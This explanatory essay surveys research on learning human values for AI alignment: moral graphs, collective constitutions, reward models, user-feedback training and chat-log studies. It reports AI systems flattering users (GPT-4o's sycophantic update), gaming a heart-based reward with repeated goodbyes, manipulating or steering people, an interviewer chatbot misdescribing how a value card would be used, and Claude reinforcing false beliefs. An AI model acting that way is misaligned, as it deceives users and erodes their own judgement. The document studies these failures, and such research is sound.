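A fixed list of values also limits what researchers can find. Schwartz's 19 values have no category for "clarity", so the same complaint about long product titles would be counted as expressing a value in one study but not in another. Researchers can compare counts between chats within a study, where the prompt and list stay the same, but a higher count in a different study doesn't mean its users cared about more things.

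### What could someone do with a person's profile?

Participants in Yun and colleagues' study were more comfortable with seeing their own profiles than with the idea of others having them. Although 70% said they hadn't felt uneasy about an AI analysing their conversations, 85% worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles. One said the amount of detail made her feel "exposed". Another said Day had seemed like a person while, in the background, "Day was taking notes".

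They also cared about who would see the results. When the interviewers asked them to imagine showing the map of their conversations to an employer, a friend or a relative, many wanted the map to be accurate for their own use but wanted to choose what others saw. Errors make this more serious, because an employer who read the PhD student's profile would conclude that he didn't care about his country's security, when the subject had never come up.

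In their chats, participants also revealed information about other people. One discussed her mother's politics, and another discussed his roommate's habits. A system that infers values from such messages could build partial profiles of people who have never used it.

A profile of someone's values can help developers adapt an assistant's replies to that person's priorities, but it could also help a system manipulate them. Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for a chatbot sounding warm and understanding to draw out information or steer a decision. A travel company's chatbot that knew the reunion planner cared most about closeness could present the expensive resort as the one place where the family would be together. Their study didn't test whether a profile makes persuasion more effective. Chatbots changed people's ratings without any profile in the Hong Kong experiment on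 moral judgements. A profile could plausibly add to that danger, but the effect hasn't been measured.

A wrong profile could still influence someone, as the student's change of mind suggests. Yun and colleagues also warn that a system might keep treating temporary states as part of who someone is, and mention one participant who chatted during exams and another who was socially anxious. Some participants had wider fears. One asked what it means to be human if people digitise so much of themselves, and worried that an AI reflecting her own views would become an echo chamber.

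Yun and colleagues recommend letting people see and limit what a system infers about them, and withdraw permission. They also want explanations to include the messages a conclusion is based on, the reasons against it and how uncertain it is, so that users can challenge it. For example, a user could easily have dismissed a score if a note had shown that the only evidence for it was one mention of a kebab.

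Koo and colleagues' system offers some privacy protections. It reads the exported chat file in the user's browser, replaces names with generic labels, and runs the labelling model on servers the university controls. The researchers then delete the messages and keep only the numbers that make up the value profile. These steps greatly reduce the chance of a private conversation leaking. However, the model still reads messages from the other people in the chat, and the profile itself is what most of Yun and colleagues' participants didn't want companies to have.

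## What is learned by asking people about their values directly?

An interviewer could ask the reunion planner why she wants everyone to come, and she might mention fairness, keeping the peace or one particular brother. Anthropic began interviewing its users because studying conversations had taught it what people use Claude for, but much less about how they feel about AI or what role they want it to play in their future.

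Asking people directly can uncover the values behind their opinions, but the questions may shape the answers, especially when a chatbot asks them and then writes up what people said. Moral Graph Elicitation, a method designed to uncover those values, illustrates both the benefit and the risk. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes how a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about difficult requests to ChatGPT. The researchers then linked the participants' values into a network, called a moral graph, that could serve as an alignment target. The Meaning Alignment Institute ran the project with funding from OpenAI.

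### Six criteria for an alignment target

Klingefjord and colleagues first propose six criteria for a good alignment target. A target can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The target gives clear guidance for particular situations |
| Generalisable | Its values carry over to situations that nobody was asked about |
| Scalable | Adding more participants produces wiser values |
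| Robust | A well-funded outsider can't easily bend it |
| Legitimate | The people affected recognise and endorse its values |
| Auditable | People can trace a reply back to the values behind it, and the values to participants |

They argue that the usual targets fail at least one of these tests. Preference data is hard to audit because it leaves out people's reasons. A written list of principles is easier to inspect but often too vague. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which defends the moral graph approach, gives the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to "be helpful" could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

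None of the six criteria tests whether people really hold the values attributed to them. Legitimacy comes closest, but it depends on what people endorse, and people can endorse an inaccurate description of themselves, as one of Day's users did.

### Values as what people pay attention to

Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". They give the example of someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend. The restaurant has to be open, but that is only a practical requirement. Looking for somewhere quiet enough for an intimate conversation counts as a value because it reflects something the person cherishes.

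The method finds such criteria by asking people what they pay attention to when they choose. The reunion planner might check that a campground has enough beds, which is an instrumental criterion. She might also look for ways to have cousins who barely know each other cook together. A value, on this definition, is a set of non-instrumental criteria, like the second, that a person often uses together. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, in which "family bonds" would be a value on its own.

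The extra detail helps with ambiguous labels, such as "authenticity" in the Claude logs. Klingefjord and colleagues describe three versions of honesty: qualifying claims to match the evidence, choosing words so that the listener won't misunderstand, and trying to say only what feels true to oneself. A model giving honest feedback on a poem would behave differently under each.

### From an interview to a value card

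Each participant chose one of three requests that a user might make to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. In the second, a parent wanted a ten-year-old to stop playing on his computer and do his homework. In the third, a user asked what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Participants told an interviewer chatbot running on GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. Many people begin with a rule or slogan, so the interviewer could look for a value behind it by asking what good the rule protects, when the participant had made a similar choice, or what someone they admire would pay attention to. It then wrote a value card with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to. Participants could ask for changes, and 97% ended up with a card.

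In one published interview, a Christian woman who chose the abortion request first answered that the girl shouldn't have an abortion, because life is sacred and abortion is murder. When the interviewer asked about a hard decision in which her faith had guided her, she recalled once thinking she was pregnant in college. She would have had an abortion then, and had been scared and more concerned about herself. Her faith had since matured, and she had changed her mind about abortion. She now tried to think about how others would feel, and looked to the Bible for guidance.

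The interviewer turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", with an instruction for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The card listed situations where those beliefs guide decisions, feelings of "loyalty and blessing", actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them.

Different people can produce nearly identical cards, so when a new card seemed to express the same value as an existing one, the software offered the participant the existing card. In a later check, 95% of participants said the merged card represented them well.

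### From two cards to a link

The next step was to decide which values should guide ChatGPT in a given context. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value may clarify what really mattered about the old one. It may also balance that value with something else that matters, an idea they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang. For example, a broader value such as respect could show when honesty should come before tact.

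Each participant compared cards by reading three short stories that GPT-4 had written about people who had moved from one value to another. For each story, the participant said whether the person had become wiser.

The "Religious Adherence" card was in a part of the graph where the top value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under this value, ChatGPT would consider the girl's own relationship with her faith, and her conscience. An invented story for these two cards might describe a youth leader who used to tell people what scripture required. After noticing that they had stopped confiding in him, he began helping them work out how to live by their faith. If enough readers agreed that he had become wiser, the graph would gain a link from the first value to the second, in a context such as "when advising someone in distress".

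Participants didn't rank every pair of values. For the parenting request, they agreed that igniting a child's curiosity was wiser than instilling discipline, because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity is the more effective way to reach it. But they didn't rank curiosity above or below a healthy family environment, because each is important in its own way.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, explains that the researchers rejected a link if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. Of the 71 possible links with enough votes, they dropped two because people disagreed about the direction. The final graph in the 2024 paper has 85 values and 100 links.

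### How the graph ranks values

Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values in each context with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if other values link to it, and a link counts for more if it comes from a value that itself has a high score. With the customary settings, the calculation is:

score = 0.15 + 0.85 × (sum of the scores of the values that link to it, each divided by that value's number of outgoing links)

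In the invented example below, some participants thought supporting the girl's own choice was wiser than three other approaches. Others thought helping her think the choice through with someone she trusts was even wiser.

| Value | Links pointing to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the options; giving medical facts; quoting scripture | 0 each | 0.15 each |
| Supporting her own choice | 3 | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.53 |
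| Thinking it through with someone she trusts | 1 | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53 = 0.60 |

Counting links would rank supporting her choice first, by three to one. PageRank ranks the trusted person first because that value receives most of the score of the value below it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to name the best person they know, then asking the people named the same question. Someone with unusual insight can reach the top this way without being widely known.

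However, the winning value in the example depends on a single link, and nobody compared that value directly with the three approaches at the bottom. The trial's 500 participants made at most about 1,500 judgements, an average of no more than 15 for each of the 100 links. A few different answers could have changed which value came first.

### What 500 Americans thought of the process

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited participants representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation. The process typically took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants. The institute reports that Republicans endorsed their own values even more strongly than Democrats did.

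Each participant saw their own card beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their card was in a fair position. The result is best known as 89% thinking the graph was fair, but participants didn't judge the whole graph. An appendix to the paper instead describes the 89% as people who endorsed the winning value over their own. That would be a much stronger finding, because people can accept that they lost a vote fairly and still think the winner is wrong.

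The researchers also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 Americans, on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant question, including whether people trusted the process. This is evidence that people like being interviewed, but it doesn't show that the interviews describe their values more accurately. The institute also warns that participants rated only the process, and that their satisfaction would probably fall once a trained model did things some of them disliked.

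When participants chose which values would be wise to apply to their request, they picked cards written for that request 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other two requests 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that the values generalise. But advice about an abortion and a question about rioters' weapons have little in common, so the cards may be broad enough to suit almost anything, which would weaken the claim that they are fine-grained.

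### Did the interviewer steer people?

*SparkMe* (2026), which tests AI interviewers, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the person's answer. By that standard, the interviewer in the abortion example asked leading questions. After the woman mentioned the Bible, it asked whether reading the Bible made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both. Her card included the words "loyalty" and "blessing", which she had never mentioned, but omitted her fear and her concern for how others feel.

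A bigger problem is that the interviewer got the woman's agreement at the end by misdescribing what the card was for. She accepted the card only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith would violate hers. The interviewer replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. When she objected again, it asked her to think only about her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her for submitting her value. But the institute's stated goal was a single model for everyone, and the published card doesn't mention her condition.

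This interview shows that someone can finish the process, and be counted among the 97%, without agreeing to how the researchers plan to use their value. It is only one of 500 interviews, so we can't tell from it how often such things happened.

A chatbot can also influence people while appearing merely curious. Teng and colleagues instructed the persuasive chatbot in their Hong Kong experiment to present itself as neutral. To make people's judgements stricter, it was to raise harms and neglected alternatives through questions and comparisons. The moral graph interviewer had no instruction to persuade, but it asked similar questions.

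Klingefjord and colleagues offer two main arguments that the cards express participants' own values. The interview asks about choices people have actually made, which are harder to invent than an opinion. And participants whose first answers sounded most ideological felt just as well represented as the others, though we might expect them to feel that the chatbot had tried to convert them. But people would also feel well represented by a card that makes their view sound more thoughtful than it is. *Full-Stack Alignment* warns that, in other methods, long dialogues make it hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from suggestions they simply accept. The same problem applies to a card that a chatbot writes and a participant approves.

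*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites evidence that changing an interviewer's instructions can dramatically alter its questions. Researchers could test the cards by having a second interviewer, with different instructions, question the same people without seeing the first card. If both interviews produced similar cards, we could be more confident that the values came from the participant.

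Repeating the interview later would also help, by showing whether people's answers change. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked the same people who should get a scarce kidney in ten sessions over two weeks. It warns that unstable answers could leave an AI system misaligned with the people whose judgements it was trained on. A value card from a single 15-minute session could also be based on unstable answers.

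### Does "wiser" hide a majority view?

A link in the moral graph still depends on votes. A religious group that makes up 1% of the population would have about five people in a representative sample of 500. People outside the group would largely decide which way of practising its faith counts as wiser, and their majority opinion would look like moral progress.

Klingefjord and colleagues reply that participants read a reason for the change and judge whether it is a good one, rather than voting for their favourite value. The institute says that in many cases a Republican and a Democrat submitted different values and then agreed that a third was wiser than either. The researchers also omit links that people disagree on too much, which leaves the model some discretion in those cases. For conflicts that no wiser value can settle, they suggest separate models for different groups, or an ordinary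 vote.

The researchers also tested whether people with relevant experience could influence the result without being in the majority. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. They described 20 values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of these interviews. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one of the 20 values, on one topic.

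The stories are the weakest part of this defence, because GPT-4 wrote them to make the change seem like an improvement. In the published story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator forces himself to stick to routines and ends up exhausted. Then a conversation about astronomy makes his eyes light up. A reader who agrees that he became wiser may be responding to the plot. GPT-4 could just as easily have written about someone who chased one interest after another and finished nothing until she learned discipline. Showing each version to half the participants would reveal how much the story affects their answers. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and say this needs more research.

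### Has anyone trained a model on a moral graph?

The 2024 paper leaves training a model to future work but suggests how it could be done. Developers would identify the context of a conversation, look up the highest-ranked card for it, and have people or a model score possible replies by how well they follow the card. In a demonstration that involved no training, GPT-4 looked up suitable cards while advising a parent whose child didn't want to take his medication.

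The institute later trained a model on values in this format, but the values didn't come from the trial's 500 participants. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, the developers fine-tuned a small open model from Meta on artificial conversations, and a language model decided what was important to attend to in each one. The trained model labels which parts of its reply follow which value so that users can inspect its reasons, but a label doesn't prove that the value caused the words.

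In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal for this work, Klingefjord promised an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper. According to the model's page, there is no paper, and the final report to funders contains no results. There is therefore no published evidence that a moral graph built by people makes a better assistant.

Training could also create new problems. A reader commenting on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, argued that a model trained hard to score well on the cards would have an incentive to manipulate whoever scores it. The demonstration avoided this because GPT-4 was only following instructions. The reader also warned against letting AI systems propose changes to the graph if those changes shape the next system. The authors hope that very capable AI could extend the graph, with people checking its reasoning.

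### Simpler questions for more people

Other projects have asked larger groups simpler questions. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. A version of Claude conducted the interviews for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

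| Project | Participants | What they did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 Americans | Discussed one request with a chatbot and judged three stories | No model trained on their graph |
| Huang, Siddarth and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | Wrote rules and voted on them | An experimental model trained on the chosen rules |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four replies to each of 5–20 prompts | Some revisions to the Model Spec |
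| Anthropic | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Answered open questions from a chatbot | Plans for further research, including on wellbeing |

### Rules that both sides support

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI saw the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" The researchers wrote 21 initial statements. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, and they contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training on principles couldn't achieve, such as a duty to report illegal activity, leaving 275 statements.

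Software sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. The researchers then favoured statements that both groups supported:

consensus score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose group A has three times as many people as group B. If 98% of A and 70% of B agree with a rule, 91% of all voters support it, but it scores only 0.69. A rule that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the less popular rule would make the public list. The researchers chose that cut-off so the list would have 95 ideas, as many as the list Anthropic was already using for Claude.

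Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained one model on each list of principles. During training, a model compared possible replies against the written principles, doing much of the judging that people usually do. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other across nine social categories, such as age and religion, and did about as well on language and mathematics. When asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe the topic positively instead of refusing to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

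Klingefjord and colleagues object that people can support some of the winning statements, such as "The AI should be fun", for quite different reasons. This is a weakness in a training target. But many of the rules began as sentences that participants wrote themselves, without an interviewer suggesting what they really meant.

### OpenAI's survey and the reasons behind it

In an OpenAI study, participants ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their choices, without having to read the Model Spec. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

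The 80% figure measures agreement between people and one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected that interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec itself.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the revisions covered political content. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. Participants also judged each reply in isolation, so someone might have favoured allowing erotica without considering how to keep it from children.

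In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the reasons that participants in this study gave. For each prompt, people rated six criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After removing unusable entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Some criteria directly conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another calls for relevant Islamic context.

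The researchers used the criteria to score new replies, then asked 982 people to rank those replies. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's average ranking in about 75% of comparisons. As with labelling values in posts, the average ranking was easier to predict than an individual's.

The scoring can also give one person a lot of influence. Each criterion's score is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and only the person who wrote in a criterion rated it. A written-in criterion rated 10 therefore gets the same score as one that 16 people rate 5 on average, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter list for each prompt, usually with four compatible criteria, but this list favours the dominant views in the group.

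### What changes when an interviewer asks why?

In December 2025, Anthropic interviewed people about their hopes and fears for AI. The interviewer asked a fixed set of questions, including what AI would do for people if they could "wave a magic wand", and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Claude then sorted the answers into categories. Professional excellence was the most common, at 18.8%, followed by personal transformation (13.7%), life management (13.5%) and more free time (11.1%).

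Many people first talked about productivity. When the interviewer asked what greater productivity would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. One office worker in Colombia recalled that AI had let them cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. A study of chat logs would probably have labelled their requests "efficiency", so the follow-up question may have revealed a value the logs would miss.

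But the follow-up question also assumes that productivity is a means to something else. Someone who simply enjoys doing their job well may feel they should name a nobler purpose, and "my family" is an easy answer. Anthropic also notes that asking about positive visions before concerns may have led people to dwell on the positive.

AI interviewers collect a lot of material. In *AInterviewer* (2026), 40 people discussed by text chat how they sought help at university, with either a trained human interviewer or an AI. The AI interviews produced more text overall, mainly because the AI wrote its questions faster. But more text doesn't show whether people mention their families because the interviewer's questions prompted them to. Anthropic could find out by leaving the follow-up out of a random sample of interviews and counting how many of those people still mention their families.

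## Can a model learn values from users' reactions?

Interviewing people about their values is slow, so developers mostly train assistants on people's reactions to replies, which are quicker to collect. The usual method fits a reward model to people's choices between replies, without identifying any values. An assistant can learn a great deal this way about what people like, but people also like flattery, and their choices rarely show which value, if any, guided them.

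### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians, which turns a pair of scores into a prediction:

chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave them unchanged. A high score therefore means only that a reply should beat the other replies, which may all be bad.

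Suppose the reward model gives the campground reply 1.2 and the resort reply 0.2. It then predicts a 73% chance that the reunion planner will pick the campground. Training widens the gap a little if she does, and narrows it by nearly three times as much if she picks the resort, because the prediction was further off. Over many thousands of choices, the scores settle where they best predict what people pick. When people disagree, the scores end up somewhere between their preferences.

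When developers then train the assistant to score well, they usually also penalise it for drifting too far from the original model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta combined several reward models, including one for helpfulness that used the Bradley–Terry method. They argue that the helpfulness model's comparisons, which came from expert annotators, may not reflect what everyday users care about.

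### One choice, three possible values

Suppose the campground reply scored one point higher than the resort reply on each of brevity, friendliness and honesty about costs. Three reward models that each scored only one of these qualities would explain the planner's choice equally well. Their scores would differ only on a new pair, in which the first reply is more honest but longer and both are equally friendly. The figures below are invented.

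| What the reward model scores | Predicted chance of picking the campground reply | Predicted chance of picking the first reply in the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 73% | 73% |
| Brevity | 73% | 27% |
| Friendly tone | 73% | 50% |

An assistant trained with the second reward model would leave out bad news to keep a reply short. Collecting more comparisons won't help if honesty, brevity and friendliness always appear in the same replies. This is a practical worry because ratings closely followed length and formatting in Chen and colleagues' study.

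### Corrections, repeats and silence

Users also react to replies without being asked, by clicking thumbs up or down, correcting the assistant, asking the same thing again or leaving. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% were the first message in a chat. The table shows each kind of follow-up message as a share of all follow-ups, with examples of how ambiguous each kind can be.

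| Follow-up message | Share of follow-ups | What it might mean |
|---|---|---|
| New request | 55% | The last reply was fine, or the user gave up on it |
| Correction, clarification or added detail | 36% | The reply fell short, or the original request was unclear |
| Same request again | 7% | The reply was poor, or the user wants another version |
| Praise | 2% | The reply was right, or just pleasant |

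*WildReward* (2026) reports a much lower figure for feedback. In its sample of 10,000 follow-ups, 17% contained negative feedback and about 82% contained no explicit feedback. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, since Jin and colleagues also counted users merely refining their request as feedback. Reactions that require a click are even rarer. Users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to about one reply in a thousand.

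Abandoned chats are the hardest to interpret. If someone planning a reunion leaves after one reply, she may have found a campground or lost patience. Methods that learn from a user's next message can't use chats that end this way, so they learn only from people who write back.

Corrections are the most informative signal because they can include a reason. "My cousins can't afford that" shows what was wrong with the assistant's suggestion and hints at what the planner cares about. Most corrections are probably less revealing. When Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, expertise, length, tone and structure were among the most common. About 85% of the users preferred a serious, formal tone, and 77% wanted a clear structure. A model trained on preferences like these may learn how people want a reply to look without learning much about their values.

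### Training on WildChat corrections

Jin and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on these conversations. To avoid training it on ChatGPT's writing, they kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama write new replies to go between them. The users' complaints were therefore about replies that were no longer in the data, and some must have been a poor fit for the new ones.

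In the first method, when a user corrects one of Llama's replies, Llama revises it to address the correction. The two versions form a preference pair, with the revision as the preferred one. If a user asked for statistics, for example, the preferred version includes them. A reward model then discards any pair in which the revision scores lower than the original. The training also uses a short description of each user's preferences, which a model writes from their past chats.

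The researchers trained Llama on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. This technique applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the assistant's own probabilities of writing each reply, so the training step needs no reward model.

Their second method covers requests where the user didn't correct the reply. Llama writes 64 replies to each request, and a reward model given the user's description picks the best and worst as a pair.

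To test the results, Jin and colleagues held back the last five conversations from each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model then judged, for each message, whether that user would prefer the new reply or ChatGPT's original one.

| How the researchers trained Llama | Wins against ChatGPT's original replies |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.5% |
| New replies written without seeing the correction | 46.3% |
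| Replies revised using the correction | 52.0% |
| Reward model with no information about the user | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the user's description | 51.3% |

About 70% of the first method's gain came without the users' corrections. Having Llama try again without them, and training it to prefer the second attempt, raised the win rate by 13.8 points, and the corrections added another 5.7. Ten people also compared replies, judging 50 messages each, and preferred the trained models to the original Llama about 73% of the time. The WildChat users themselves didn't judge the replies in either test.

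Filtering the data mattered even more. The first method gained 23.4 points on the user-based test when the researchers filtered the data with reward models, but only 2.5 without filtering. Users' reactions were full of bad prompts, harmful requests and inconsistent demands. But filtering also meant that the reactions Llama learned from depended on the preferences already built into an existing reward model. Variety helped too, as data from 1,268 people worked better than the same amount from ten.

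Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with preference pairs. They give the model the user's next message in advance and compare how likely it is to write each word of its earlier reply with and without that knowledge:

signal for a word = log(probability with the next message ÷ probability without it)

Suppose a user asks for an email and then asks for a more formal version. The model might have a 30% chance of opening with "Hey" given only the first request, but a 3% chance given both. The training signal for "Hey" is log(0.03 ÷ 0.30) = −2.3, which is negative, so training makes the word less likely next time. If the user's next message is about something else, the two probabilities are nearly equal and training changes little.

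Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen for their feedback raised one small model's win rate on a standard test from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on unselected conversations raised it to 50.7% and made the model slightly worse at mathematics and coding. Adapting to a single simulated user worked far better. After 200 exchanges with a language model playing a user who wanted short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original over 95% of the time, though that user's preferences were simple and fixed. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish a reasonable correction from an attempt to push the model into unsafe behaviour.

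### Hearts for saying goodbye

A correction at least shows what should change, while a heart or a thumbs-up shows only that the user was pleased, and an assistant can please people without helping them.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart from users of Meta's chatbot. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts real users gave.

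The researchers then added this reward model to the ones for helpfulness and safety, with a small or larger weight, and tested the resulting assistants on real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, and the assistant learned to say goodbye. In some chats, the version with the larger weight repeatedly wished people a wonderful day while they were still typing. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and their tone became noticeably more cheerful. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

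Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to only about 28 more per 100,000 replies. All users got the new personality, including the vast majority who never click on anything. Han and colleagues consider the smaller weight a reasonable balance, and the assistant trained with it showed no repeated goodbyes. But they found that weight only by trying different ones, and they consider the general problem unsolved.

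### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious version of this problem. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

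The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable replies. In its early assessment, the new signal and other changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. We therefore can't attribute the whole failure to the ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

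The checks before release also depended on what people liked. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its measures included thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. The same kind of rating had helped cause the problem, so the test was unlikely to expose it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

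OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure. If ChatGPT encourages someone to quit their job, they can click thumbs up within seconds, but they may need a year to find out whether the advice was good.

### High ratings, and some later regret

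In January 2026, Anthropic researchers reported on a related problem in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They used Clio to examine 1.5 million Claude chats from one week in December 2025, looking for conversations that could disempower the user. By this they mean leading someone to form false beliefs, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values.

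A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm. They distinguished three kinds:

- In reality distortion, Claude confirms doubtful beliefs, for example that a user's neighbours are part of a plot.
- In value judgement distortion, the user lets Claude decide what is right or who is a bad person.
- In action distortion, Claude makes personal decisions for the user or writes messages that the user sends unchanged.

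The reunion planner would be of the second kind if she kept asking Claude whether her brother was being selfish and took its answer as final.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of chats, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of chats about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. People are also most likely to talk about their values in personal chats.

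Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 chats that users had rated. For all three kinds, chats with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated chat. A developer who trained an assistant on these ratings could reward it for taking over people's judgement.

Ratings were well below average in chats with signs of actual harm, where users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and later regretted it. They came back and said things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But when users had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, the ratings were still above average. Most of these users continued to hold those beliefs, and users can only rate a chat lower out of regret if they realise that something has gone wrong.

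Signs of misjudged actions appeared in 0.018% of the December chats, and the true figure is probably higher, because few people return to the same conversation to say they regret following the advice. The comparison of ratings is also limited, because people who rate chats aren't typical users and the researchers couldn't see how the same person would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. Sharma and colleagues also note that some people may want to hand over certain decisions and be right to do so.

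They also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. This result is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but it also means ordinary preference training wouldn't remove the problem.

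### Working backwards from choices to principles

If developers knew what a set of preferences rewarded, they could catch some of these problems before training. Two methods are meant to describe, in plain words, what the preferences reward.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with pairs of replies and a record of which one people chose. A language model reads each pair and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each principle to all the pairs, and the researchers keep the ones that best reproduce people's choices. These principles form a short constitution, like those that developers write to train a model on written rules.

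In one test, the researchers reversed every choice in a set of human comparisons, so that the reply most people had rejected counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o without a constitution agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution drawn from 65 of them, it agreed with 66% of those it hadn't seen. The constitution must have carried information about the reversed choices, since following it meant departing from the model's usual judgments.

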